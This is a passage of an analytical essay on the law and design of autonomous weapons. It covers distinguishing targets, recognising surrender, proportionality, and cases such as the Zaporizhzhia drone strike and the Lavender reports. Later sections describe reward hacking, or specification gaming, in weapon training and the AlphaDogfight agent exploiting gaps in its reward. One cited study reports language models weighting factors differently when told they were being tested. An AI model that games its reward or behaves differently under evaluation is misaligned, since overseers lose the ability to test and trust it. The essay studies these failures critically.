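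However, it does not deal with intention. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he means to sell them, but if he means to help the enemy, he loses it while he is doing so. A camera would record the same theft in either case. A farmer who aims his rifle at a man breaking into his barn raises a similar difficulty, especially if the man is a soldier. A human patrol could also misjudge these cases, but it can question the person first.

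The disagreement about wounded soldiers is mostly over how much an attacker has to notice. The Protocol protects wounded soldiers who are incapable of defending themselves, but not those who go on fighting. Wood stresses that how well attackers can tell the difference depends on their position. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before shooting him. A pilot making repeated passes over the same trench cannot, and is not legally required to. Wood would likewise judge an autonomous weapon by its distance from the fighting and the quality of its sensors.

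That seems a fair reading of the law, but it helps users of small drones less than it first appears to. A quadcopter that flies into a trench takes pictures at close range, so its users are in a position much more like the infantryman's than the pilot's and can't easily claim that they had no way of knowing.

The ICRC adds that a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, and that the wounded behave in many different ways. Some lie still and some gesture incoherently from pain. Others move towards the enemy line to surrender and get medical care, which may look much like an advance from above.

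### Whether a model could learn to recognise surrender

The law protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Wood takes this to mean that the person surrendering must make that intention plain, so attackers don't have to guess it. Soldiers can lay down their weapons and raise their hands, show a white flag or call out. Aircraft can waggle their wings, and ships can lower their flags. Most of these signals are visible patterns, which Wood thinks machines can learn.

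The ICRC replies that there is no agreed list of signals. France and Belgium, for instance, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Movements can also be ambiguous. In sensor data, a soldier putting a rifle down may look like one about to raise it and fire.

Designers could avoid some of this by making the weapon hold fire whenever someone might be surrendering. This would protect more people, but it would also let some enemies escape by pretending to surrender. Feigning surrender to attack is a war crime called perfidy, but an army that expected it would have a reason to choose a less cautious setting.

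There is little evidence that a fielded weapon can recognise surrender. Wood writes that some existing systems already do, citing South Korean point-defence systems, which guard a fixed position. In the supporting footnote, however, Wood writes only that these systems "are claimed" to give spoken warnings, demand surrender and recognise several signs of it. Both of the footnote's sources date from 2015, and Wood reports no test results. Recognising surrender is also easier for a gun at a fixed post, which can issue a warning and wait for the response, than for an attack drone in its final dive, which has a second or two and usually no loudspeaker.

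There is no obvious reason why software could not learn to recognise raised hands and a dropped rifle. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2015, and the ICRC offers no test results for its view that these weapons cannot do it reliably. Training data would be a problem, though, because developers would need many examples of people surrendering at night, in smoke, lying down and seen from overhead, along with examples of similar movements that are not surrender, such as throwing a grenade. Real surrenders are much rarer in drone footage than vehicles, and someone has to judge what each person meant. The weapon must also keep checking until the last moment and be able to turn away, because checking only when it selects a target would not protect someone who drops his rifle a second later.

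The same division applies to hostile conduct. A model might well learn to detect a person firing at a patrol, but it could not learn from pictures of the theft to distinguish between the two weapon thieves, because the pictures don't show how they differ.

### Whether distinction limits weapons or their use

The ICRC concludes that a treaty should restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military objectives by nature, and should prohibit those designed or used to attack people. It argues that the risk is high for objects that are lawful targets only by location, purpose or use, and that lawful use against people is hard to imagine in realistic combat. It does not claim that every use outside these limits would be unlawful. It describes both limits as grounded in present practice, but the Ukrainian trial of 2024 showed that practice is already moving away from them.

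Wood, who also wrote the article on reliability standards, thinks this conclusion rests on a mistake. Distinction governs attacks, so a weapon that recognizes targets poorly can still be lawful if it is used in the right place, at the right time and against the right kind of target. Nobody expects a hand grenade to tell soldiers from civilians. On this view, an anti-tank weapon that confuses tanks with bulldozers may be unlawful to use beside a working quarry but lawful to use in a desert that civilians have left. If so, the critics' argument shows only that a match with the profile is not enough evidence by itself. A commander can supply the missing evidence by choosing where and when to use the weapon.

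This is a good reply to the claim that the argument from status rules out all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC doesn't make that claim, and the two sides would reach the same answer on tanks in an empty desert. They also nearly agree on the most extreme case. The ICRC argues that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity, especially in swarms, may amount to denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Wood accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would be unlawful for this reason. He infers that autonomous weapons need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat, or limits on their use that have the same effect, such as a single strike with no second attack on the wounded.

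The ICRC and Wood disagree about mistakes that the commander expects. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Wood thinks a similar use against tanks, in an area with construction vehicles, could be lawful if destroying the tanks matters enough and no weapon that discriminates better is available. He treats damage to the civilian vehicles as incidental harm, which the law permits within limits, while the ICRC treats it as the result of an attack on them.

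Wood defends his view with an invented case. The people inside an enemy command centre in a city are mostly soldiers, but there are usually five to ten civilians too, such as cleaners and secretaries. The attacker can drop a guided bomb that will kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very well and weapons less well. The attacker knows that the drone will kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that the attacker would even be obliged to use the drone, since it kills fewer civilians.

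The natural objection is that the bomb kills a cleaner who happens to be in the building, while the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood answers that a drone does not act but carries out a process that a person started, and that this person directed the attack at the command centre. The ICRC, however, counts each engagement as a separate attack. On that view, the shot at the cleaner is an attack on a civilian, and the commander launched the drone expecting it. The case therefore depends on what counts as one attack. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but does not specify how to count them when one decision leads to twenty shots.

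Wood's argument is strongest for a target like this building, which is lawful to attack in its own right. It is weaker for a drone that searches farmland for anything resembling a tank. Unless intelligence indicates that tanks are there, the commander has no particular objective in mind, and the Protocol forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. The command centre case also doesn't consider other weapons the attacker might have. If the attacker had a similar drone with an operator watching its video, the operator could spare the cleaner. By Wood's own reasoning about minimising harm, the attacker would then have to use the drone with an operator if feasible.

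Wood's example also assumes that the commander knows about the brooms. Users of a learned profile may discover such a mistake only after an attack, as with the infrared sensor and the radiators, when it is too late to choose a place and time that would avoid it.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The best-documented deaths from a drone with learned targeting show how much can go wrong outside the recogniser. On 6 July 2026, about six Russian Molniya drones attacked Zaporizhzhia in south-eastern Ukraine without transmitting any radio signals, according to Meduza. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the original New York Times report, gives the fullest account of what followed. Operators had sent one drone to a particular petrol station to pick its own target there, most likely the propane tanks it had reportedly learned to recognise.

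Before reaching the station, the drone failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men whom the news site The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

People made the first error before launch, when they chose the category of target. Petrol stations and their propane tanks are normally civilian objects. A station that fuels military vehicles can become a military objective, but none of these reports suggests that this one did. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia has been aiming autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks in the city, as well as at military recruitment centres, and that the reason is unclear. PBS's *Ukraine hit a Russian oil refinery for the second time* also reports that Russian forces have increasingly targeted Ukrainian petrol stations,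 and that attacks on five of them in one night killed a woman in the Dnipropetrovsk region. If the station was civilian, the attack was unlawful, and recognising propane tanks more accurately would only have made the drone more likely to hit one.

Nothing in the reports shows that the software mistook one object for another, and it may not yet have identified any target when the drone crashed. A flight failure put the explosion where it happened, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates without AI could have hit the same wall. The targeting would have caused the crash if the software had already locked on to a tank behind the building and was steering straight at it, but it is unclear from the reports whether this happened.

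Ukrainian officials, military officers and drone experts supplied most of the account, and parts of it are inference. According to Kramer, air defence commanders first surmised that the drones were autonomous from their Nvidia computers and missing antennas. Officials said the terrain images and target code came from an unencrypted computer. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as a preprogrammed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. However, The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has found the same model of computer in a Russian cruise missile, so the computer alone is weaker evidence that any one drone was autonomous.

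The accounts also differ on which wreck the evidence came from. Kramer writes that a forensic team examined debris from the fatal strike and from others in the city, and links the unencrypted computer to the fatal attack. The Insider writes that experts found the computers in the wreckage of other drones. Meduza points out that the remains of the fatal drone do not appear in the New York Times article, and the two wrecks officials showed reporters came from drones that had not exploded. There is therefore good evidence that Russia was sending drones of this type into the city. The fatal drone was probably looking for a propane tank, but that claim is based on the word of Ukrainian officials and perhaps partly on what they found in similar drones.

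Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, makes the broader claim that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The broader claim can't be right if deaths from mines count as deaths without a human in the loop.

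### A group on a forest trail

The Zaporizhzhia drone was searching for an object. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) contains 43 invented scenarios, including harder cases that involve people. LAWS is the UN's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems. Each scenario has a list of legal questions, but Puscas (2026) stresses in *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* that the compendium does not answer them.

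In one scenario, the states Alpha and Beta are at war, and small groups of Beta soldiers are slipping through a forest on Alpha's side of the border. A few civilians live there in isolated settlements and move irregularly, depending on weather and daylight. As night falls, Alpha's sensors detect a group on a narrow trail heading towards the contested zone. They are carrying long objects that nobody can identify at that distance. Thick vegetation blocks the view, and contact with headquarters is intermittent. Alpha's forces may engage only Beta personnel whom they have positively identified.

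On these facts, neither an autonomous weapon nor a soldier should fire. The long objects could be rifles, tools or firewood, much like the brooms in the command centre. Even seeing rifles would not be enough to identify lawful targets, because villagers in a forest may own hunting rifles. Beta uniforms would almost be enough, at least until the first shot wounded someone, because soldiers too badly wounded to fight are protected.

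Persi Paoli and colleagues also let users vary the conditions. In the favourable version, several days of surveillance have confirmed repeated hostile movement, civilians are few and keep away from the infiltration routes, and gaps in the trees allow identification. The commander then has evidence about the place that a single image could not provide. Wood's approach might allow a weapon confined to that trail for that night, if it could also deal with people who were wounded or surrendered. The ICRC would still object, because the targets are people whose status can change after the weapon is activated.

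The weapon's task matters as much as the conditions. One option in the scenario is to use the weapon to cut off the enemy's retreat once the group has scattered. Fleeing soldiers are still lawful targets, since retreating is not surrendering. But villagers would also run from gunfire, and some of the soldiers might by then be wounded. A target profile based on movement away from the shooting would match all of them, and with the radio link failing, nobody could be sure of calling the weapon off.

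One question in the compendium is whether the weapon could instead be used like a properly marked minefield. Fences and warning signs would be there to keep the villagers out, and the fence would then be the commander's main reason for expecting only soldiers inside. But the villagers might still need the trail to get home, and the fence would not protect a soldier inside who was wounded or wanted to surrender.

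## Proportionality: whether the weighing of civilian harm can be learned

An attack on a lawful target may still be illegal because of the harm it would do to civilians. If a drone correctly identifies an enemy tank beside a block of flats, someone has to compare the harm to the people in the flats with the value of destroying the tank. Software trained on past decisions could produce an answer in a fraction of a second, but lawyers and engineers disagree about whether this could count as making the comparison the law requires.

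### The parts of the rule

The rule has three parts: the expected civilian harm, the anticipated military advantage, and the judgement whether the harm is excessive compared with the advantage. As with distinction, whether a commander complied depends on what they could reasonably have known beforehand. A commander who attacks expecting to kill forty civilians for a trivial military gain has broken the rule even if the bomb fails to explode.

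Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, draws the same distinction between forecast and outcome in moral terms. A commander chooses plan A, which is forecast to kill ten civilians, over plan B, which is forecast to kill a hundred, but the true figures are the reverse. The choice was right given the evidence, even though the facts made it wrong. Chapa concludes that armed forces have a duty to improve their forecasts, because better forecasts make it more likely that the choice the evidence supports is also right given the facts. This is probably the best argument for using software in proportionality judgements.

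The usual test for whether civilian harm is "excessive" is what a reasonable military commander would have decided. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian injury differently. It also thought that commanders from different armies would not always agree in close cases. The law therefore allows a range of answers, which matters for anyone training a model on them.

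### What a machine could estimate

Estimating expected harm is mostly a forecasting problem, and armed forces have become much better at the physical side of it. According to Chapa, the radius within which half of the bombs fall was about 1,200 feet for American bombers in the Second World War and 25 feet for laser-guided bombs in the Vietnam War. Engineers can also model how a blast travels through a particular kind of wall. Software could combine drone video, phone signals and the time of day to help estimate who is likely to be nearby.

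Simulation software might help most with indirect harm, which planners often describe only vaguely. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, considers an electrical substation that supplies both an army and a city. Without a model, planners know that a blackout would affect hospitals and water pumps but cannot say for how long. Software that simulates the grid can estimate how long the power would be off and which districts would lose water. A commander who has that estimate will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

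Military advantage is also partly a forecast. A program can estimate the chance that a missile will destroy a radar, but the military value of destroying it depends on what the commander plans to do next.

"Excessive" is a value judgement. Two officers could agree that a strike will kill four civilians and has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a rocket launcher, and still disagree about whether to go ahead. No further measurement would show that either was wrong. Interpreting the word "expected" also requires a judgement. A strike that will kill the two people who live in a house and a strike with a 2 per cent chance of killing all hundred guests at a wedding both cause two deaths on average, and the treaty has no rule on whether a commander should treat them alike.

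### How armed forces estimate collateral damage now

A public 2012 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff outlines the American method, which has five levels. Staff begin by confirming the target and checking whether civilians or protected sites lie within a set distance of it. If so, they consider smaller or more precise weapons, and then fuses and directions of attack that would confine the blast. They estimate casualties only at the fifth level, using the type of building and tables of how many people such buildings hold by day and by night. The instruction warns that the method leaves out malfunctioning weapons and passers-by nobody knew about.

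The estimate then determines who has to approve the strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the American "non-combatant casualty value". If a strike is expected to kill more civilians than this number, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The threshold was reportedly 30 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Both figures are second-hand, from leaked documents and press reports.

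The estimate and the threshold both leave out the military advantage, so neither is a proportionality judgement. Five expected civilian deaths might be acceptable if the target is a launcher about to fire on a city, and plainly excessive if it is a lorry carrying spare uniforms. A strike can therefore be unlawful when the expected deaths are well below the threshold, or lawful when they are above it.

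Critics worry that staff will forget this once they are shown a number. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, warns that AI tools may reduce the assessment to a numerical computation. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) expects protection for civilians to gradually weaken as states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. But the habit is older than machine learning, and *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces it to the Vietnam War.

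### What a model would learn from past decisions

Suppose an army wants software to make the whole judgement and trains it on the files of past reviews. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each reviewer scores a strike as its military advantage minus a weight times the expected civilian deaths, and approves any strike that scores above zero. If a strike has an advantage of 10 and is expected to kill two civilians, a reviewer whose weight is 3 scores it 10 − 3 × 2 = 4 and approves, while a reviewer whose weight is 8 scores it 10 − 8 × 2 = −6 and refuses.

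If the software learns to predict the scores, and both reviewers saw a similar mix of strikes, it ends up with an average of their weights. The average is closer to the weights of the reviewer who completed more files.

| Share of files from the lenient reviewer | Learned weight | Score of the strike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | −1 | Refused |
| 60% | 5.0 | 0 | Borderline |
| 70% | 4.5 | +1 | Approved |

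Neither reviewer holds any of these weights. The weights change from the first row to the last because the lenient reviewer worked more shifts, not because either reviewer changed their mind.

The result also depends on whether the files record scores or only yes-or-no decisions. If they record only approvals and refusals, and the lenient reviewer wrote 60 per cent of them, the single weight that fits best is 3, because approving every disputed strike matches more of the files than refusing them all. The strict reviewer's objections then have no effect. In this example, the choice between scores and yes-or-no labels determines whether two people are likely to die.

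A lawyer could not read the weight on civilian harm from a real model's fitted numbers, just as an engineer cannot read a learned target profile from them. Testers would have to infer the weight by changing one fact at a time and watching the decisions. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, used this method on 20 language models. The decision was whether to start a war, which is a different legal question from whether one attack is proportionate, but the same method applies. Chupilkin set five factors, including civilian victims and the chance of success, to "high" or "low" in all 32 combinations and asked each model how willing it was to go to war.

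The chance of success carried the most weight for 17 of the 20 models. Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values, and civilian victims became the heaviest factor for 12 of them. This happened mainly because models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight on civilian victims showed no clear general increase. The weights measured in a test may therefore differ from those a model applies in use.

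### Tests on proportionality cases

Researchers have begun to test language models on the law of attacks, but the tests mostly don't require a model to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military rules, and the models scored between 81 and 95 per cent. In one question, destroying a target would bring a "significant" advantage and probably kill 15 civilians, and the model has to choose what limits the attack. The right answer is that the harm must not be excessive and that the attacker must take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

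In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer by giving nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and asking for a plan of action. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law at 92 per cent of the points where a legal limit applied. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 per cent, and lower when the researchers compressed them to save memory. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total. The small models often made basic errors, such as approving strikes on hospitals without accounting for their legal protection, while the large ones more often misjudged the balance between civilian harm and military advantage.

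Three experts in military law turned proportionality into a checklist based on earlier cases, and three language models used it to score the answers. The percentages therefore measure agreement with those experts' interpretation of proportionality. The three scoring models were also among the nine being tested, which could have biased the scores in their favour, although the fixed checklist should have limited this. The gap between large and small models is too wide for such a bias to explain. This gap matters for weapons because a drone with no radio link has to carry its own computer, which limits the size of the model it can run.

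Drinkall tried to measure how many civilian deaths models would tolerate. Three older models played governments in a simulated crisis, and each type of civilian or partly civilian target had a fixed number of expected deaths, such as 5 for a bridge and 30 for a railway station. The average for the targets they chose rose from 16.5 early in the crisis to 27.7 near the end. Drinkall presents these figures as relative measures of harm. They cannot show that the strikes were disproportionate, because the simulation gave the targets no value for military advantage. The average also includes strikes on hospitals and refugee camps, and deliberate attacks on those break the rule of distinction whatever the military advantage.

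### A comparison without a scale or an answer key

One objection to this approach is that lives and military gains have no common unit, so the "10" in the example does not measure a quantity of anything. Legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, whose work appears in the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), concludes that decision-support systems cannot make the contextual, qualitative and value-based judgements that proportionality requires.

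The usual reply is that commanders already make this comparison, and their decisions imply a weight even if they don't think in numbers. An officer who accepts the example's advantage of 10 and approves the strike is acting as if the weight were below 5. A formula could therefore imitate a consistent commander. But someone still has to assign the 10, and the reply does not answer the part of the objection about who does the reasoning. The legal duty falls on people, so a commander who adopts the software's output without understanding it has not really made the assessment.

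A more practical problem is that the labels in the training data are hard to verify. Someone can in principle check whether a photograph labelled "tank" shows a tank by inspecting the object, but a strike file records only what a reviewer decided. Some past approvals were probably unlawful, and a model trained on them would learn to repeat the mistake consistently. Courts have ruled on too few proportionality cases to supply thousands of corrected labels. The actual death toll is no substitute, because the law judges the attacker by what was foreseeable. Refused strikes also leave no record of the harm they would have done, so a model that forecasts casualties learns only from approved strikes.

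Instead of using the old files, an army could ask a panel of lawyers and officers to judge invented cases, much as Li and colleagues used experts to write their checklist. The panel would still disagree, but it could argue about the close cases and deliberately settle on a weight for civilian harm, which is better than inheriting a weight that depends on which officers were on duty.

### Advantage that changes and harm that nobody recorded

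The ICRC points out that the advantage of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. Suppose two drones are flying to a bridge, and the first one closes it to traffic. The advantage of a second hit might fall from 10 to 1. With the lenient reviewer's weight of 3 and two expected deaths, the score drops from 4 to −5, although the bridge and the people near it may look much the same on the second drone's camera. If that drone has no radio, it cannot receive word that the plan has changed.

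The same problem affects training. A reviewer may approve a strike on one bridge on Monday and refuse a strike on a similar bridge on Tuesday because the army has called off its advance. If the file does not mention the advance, the model may learn to treat the refusal as a sign of greater concern for civilians, or as random noise.

A commander could enter a value for the military advantage by hand before launch and set it to expire after, say, twenty minutes. That would work for one known target but less well for a weapon that might strike several, because states disagree about how broadly to assess advantage. Some states, including the United States and Britain, assess it from the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this within limits. If autonomous weapons strike radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system, the value of each strike can reflect its contribution to that attack.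 Strikes that are not part of the same attack need separate assessments.

Missing records distort the estimate of civilian harm. Geairon notes that data from war zones often omit improvised repairs, informal supply routes and other ways people cope when services fail. The loss of a school or a temporary shelter is also hard to quantify. A planning tool may therefore rate a strike as nearly harmless because the harm falls on things missing from its data.

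In the scoring example, such a gap has the same effect as a lower weight. If the strict reviewer, whose weight is 8, relies on software that counts only one of the two people likely to die, the score becomes 10 − 8 × 1 = 2 and the strike goes ahead. The reviewer meant to apply a weight of 8 but in effect applied a weight of 4. Auditing the weight would not reveal this, because the error is in the death count.

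People working from the same records would miss the same deaths, but they can notice that a town of that size must have a clinic and ask why the map shows none. Geairon still thinks the software could make commanders more careful if its workings are open to challenge and they treat its forecasts as a starting point.

### Whether a stated weight is better than a hidden one

Defenders of automation can fairly say that the weight human commanders give to civilian harm is also hidden. Officers differ from one another, and the same officer may decide differently after a colleague has been killed. Nobody can test a commander on a thousand cases to measure that weight. If an army had to write down the weight it uses, lawyers could examine it before the weapon was used, and a government could be asked to defend it.

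This is a strong argument for weights that people choose and publish. It is a much weaker argument for learned weights, which no one has stated and testers can only estimate. An army might also not want to publish its weights, because an enemy who knew them could place just enough civilians around a target to prevent an attack.

In 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known proposal for written limits, an "ethical governor" that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. The governor first checks that the mission's orders call for the attack and that no written prohibition drawn from the laws of war forbids it. It then searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even that combination would cause more harm than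 is allowed for a target of that importance, the robot does not fire.

In one simulated case, an armed drone found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the fighters were in a cemetery, which was on its list of protected places. The list worked in this case, but the decision did not require the governor to weigh anything.

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, divided proportionality into two problems. The "easy" problem is to choose the weapon and aim point that do the least collateral harm. The "hard" one is to decide whether the remaining harm is justified. Arkin's governor helps solve the easy problem, but for the hard one it relies on people to have ranked the target's importance and set the permitted harm in advance. Human Rights Watch objected in 2012 that no such programming could anticipate the situations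 a robot would meet. Arkin's critics also doubted that sensors could supply the facts the governor needed. Since 2009, that objection has weakened for recognizing tanks but not for counting the people in a cellar.

### Preset caps and the Lavender allowances

A cap on collateral damage is a simpler substitute for judgement. In 2013 the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher suggested that people could set a conservative cap for a type of target, and that the weapon would hold fire above it. If the cap is zero expected civilian deaths or injuries, little is left to weigh except damage to property and indirect harm. The ICRC's proposal to confine these weapons to places without civilians has much the same effect.

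A higher cap is conservative only if the target is valuable enough. With a weight of 3, two deaths are acceptable only when the advantage is above 6, so a cap of two would allow strikes on targets worth much less. The cap also applies to each strike separately, so thirty drones that each stay within a cap of two could kill a total of sixty people.

Israel's war in Gaza is the most disputed example of such numbers. In April 2024 the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of a program called Lavender. The officers said it rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to two of the officers, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. It reportedly authorised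 more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander on several occasions.

Lavender was decision-support software, not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes and other forces carried them out. The reports did not say that it had learned how many civilian deaths to allow. Officers had set those limits, which worked as preset weights. If the army valued a civilian life equally in both cases, then by allowing 100 civilian deaths for a commander and 15 to 20 for a junior militant, it valued the commander five to seven times as highly. The numbers do not show how highly it valued the junior militant, which is what most of the legal argument is about.

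The officers also described how software estimated the number of people at home. If half of a neighbourhood's residents had fled, the software counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five. Such an estimate can be right on average but wrong for every house, since most families leave together or stay together. If a building normally held 30 people, the software would count 15, which is within the reported allowance, whether the building was empty or full.

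The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the program was a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said analysts examined each target independently, officers assessed the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike, and it did not attack when the harm would be excessive. But in December 2024, The New York Times separately reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after Hamas's attack that day, but said it had followed the law.

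The reporting on the allowances is therefore stronger than the evidence about what Lavender did. Israel's legal defence depends on its claim that each target was individually assessed after the software produced its output. The officers told +972 that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. If an autonomous weapon used the same allowance, nobody would have even 20 seconds after launch to notice that the building was full of people.

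## How learned objectives come to differ from what designers intended

Officers chose the allowances reported in Gaza, but a weapon trained on rewards, or on recordings of its operators, can end up applying a threshold that nobody chose. Its designers may have wanted it to hold fire when in doubt, then discover from its strikes that it fires at anything with at least a one-in-four chance of being a tank.

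### What a weapon's learned values are

A weapon's learned values are the trade-offs that its choices reveal, whether or not anyone intended them. The term does not imply that the weapon has feelings or beliefs. If a drone fires at objects with a 60 per cent chance of being military but spares those with a 55 per cent chance, a tester can infer from those choices alone how much weight it gives to avoiding a wrongful strike. The weight it gives to civilian deaths can be inferred in the same way.

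In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, including some it had never encountered, and ran every pair 100 times to see which object it reached first. They used the results to give each object a score, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the pairs that Brown and Young had left out of the calculation. The agents' choices mostly fitted a ranking, even though nothing in the training had rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects.

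### A reward that states the wrong thing

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated reward in a way the designers did not want. Ordinary reward values can lead to it. Suppose designers train a drone's firing policy by giving it 10 points for hitting a valid target, −50 for hitting a protected object and 0 for holding fire. If *p* is the probability that the object is a valid target, firing earns an average of 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) points. This is positive only if *p* is above 50/60, so the best policy fires whenever the probability of a valid target is above about 83 per cent.

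Someone then notices that many drones come back unused and adds a 5-point penalty for each one. The penalty seems reasonable because a wasted flight costs money, but holding fire now scores −5, so firing scores better whenever it averages more than −5. The threshold for firing falls to 75 per cent, although the penalty for hitting a protected object is still 50.

Incomplete records can do more damage than the charge. A simulation stores the identity of every object, so it can penalise every wrongful hit. An army that trains on real missions can penalise only the wrongful hits that somebody discovers afterwards, and the strike usually destroys the drone's camera. Suppose staff record only one wrongful hit in five as wrongful and the rest score 0. The average penalty for a wrongful hit is then 10 points. With the charge still in place, the best policy fires when 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) is above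 −5, that is, when *p* is above 25 per cent.

| Scoring | Average score for a wrongful hit | Score for holding fire | Best policy fires when |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | −50 | 0 | at least 83% sure |
| With the charge for returning unused | −50 | −5 | at least 75% sure |
| With one wrongful hit in five recorded, no charge | −10 | 0 | at least 50% sure |
| With both | −10 | −5 | at least 25% sure |
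| With both, and unrecorded wrongful hits counted as valid | −2 | −5 | always |

Nobody chose the 25 per cent threshold, at which the policy accepts three wrongful hits for each valid one. A tester who saw only the policy's choices would conclude that a wrongful hit counts a third as much as a valid one, but in the reward function it counts five times as much.

On the road where 49 per cent of the recogniser's alarms were correct, a policy with a threshold of 75 or 83 per cent would not fire on an alarm alone. A policy with a threshold of 25 per cent would fire on every alarm and destroy about as many civilian vehicles as military ones.

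The last row of the table may be the most realistic. Most of the Ukrainian hit rates measure whether drones reached the object they were flying at, and an army that scored its drones this way would count wrongful hits as successes. The thresholds describe the best possible policy for each reward, which a real policy only approximates. The threshold appears nowhere in the software, so someone would have to notice the change by looking at the strikes.

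Even when designers choose every reward and penalty deliberately, the sizes may not match how much they care about each outcome. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of simulated air combat, the designers set an especially high penalty for flying out of bounds because it might otherwise happen too rarely for the agent to learn from it. An agent that shot down two opponents and then crossed the boundary was supposed to end with a negative score. Taken literally, this scoring means that leaving the simulated area outweighs two kills. The designers presumably just wanted the agent to learn to stay in bounds, but training treats a penalty the same way whether it was chosen to help the agent learn or to reflect the designers' values.

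### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known military example of an agent ignoring rules left out of its reward comes from a simulator. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, set up the AlphaDogfight Trials to see whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s. On 20 August 2020 the winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation.

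Heron's agent had learned by trial and error. It turned straight towards its opponent, fired its gun head-on and broke away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy training rules forbid such attacks and normally keep pilots at least 500 feet apart. The distance prevents accidents and also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The tactic was very successful by the contest's measure, as Heron's agent scored 213 kills against the other agents and died 16 times.

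Whether the head-on attacks count as specification gaming depends on whose intentions matter. Heron's engineers wanted to win a contest that allowed such attacks, and they won it. An air force also wants its aircraft back, so it would need a reward that accounted for debris and collisions. It might still want an aircraft with nobody on board to be less cautious. Peter Singer of the think tank New America suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that AI pilots could absorb enemy fire to shield human ones.

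The simulator may also have helped. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the competition for DARPA, said the agent could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that the organisers hadn't considered (The Next Web, 2020). That would be specification gaming by any definition, but Javorsek offered it only as a possibility. The runner-up, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, which is some evidence that the win was not a fluke of one agent. But both agents presumably learned in the same simulator, so both could have exploited the same flaw.

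### What the X-62A flights did about it

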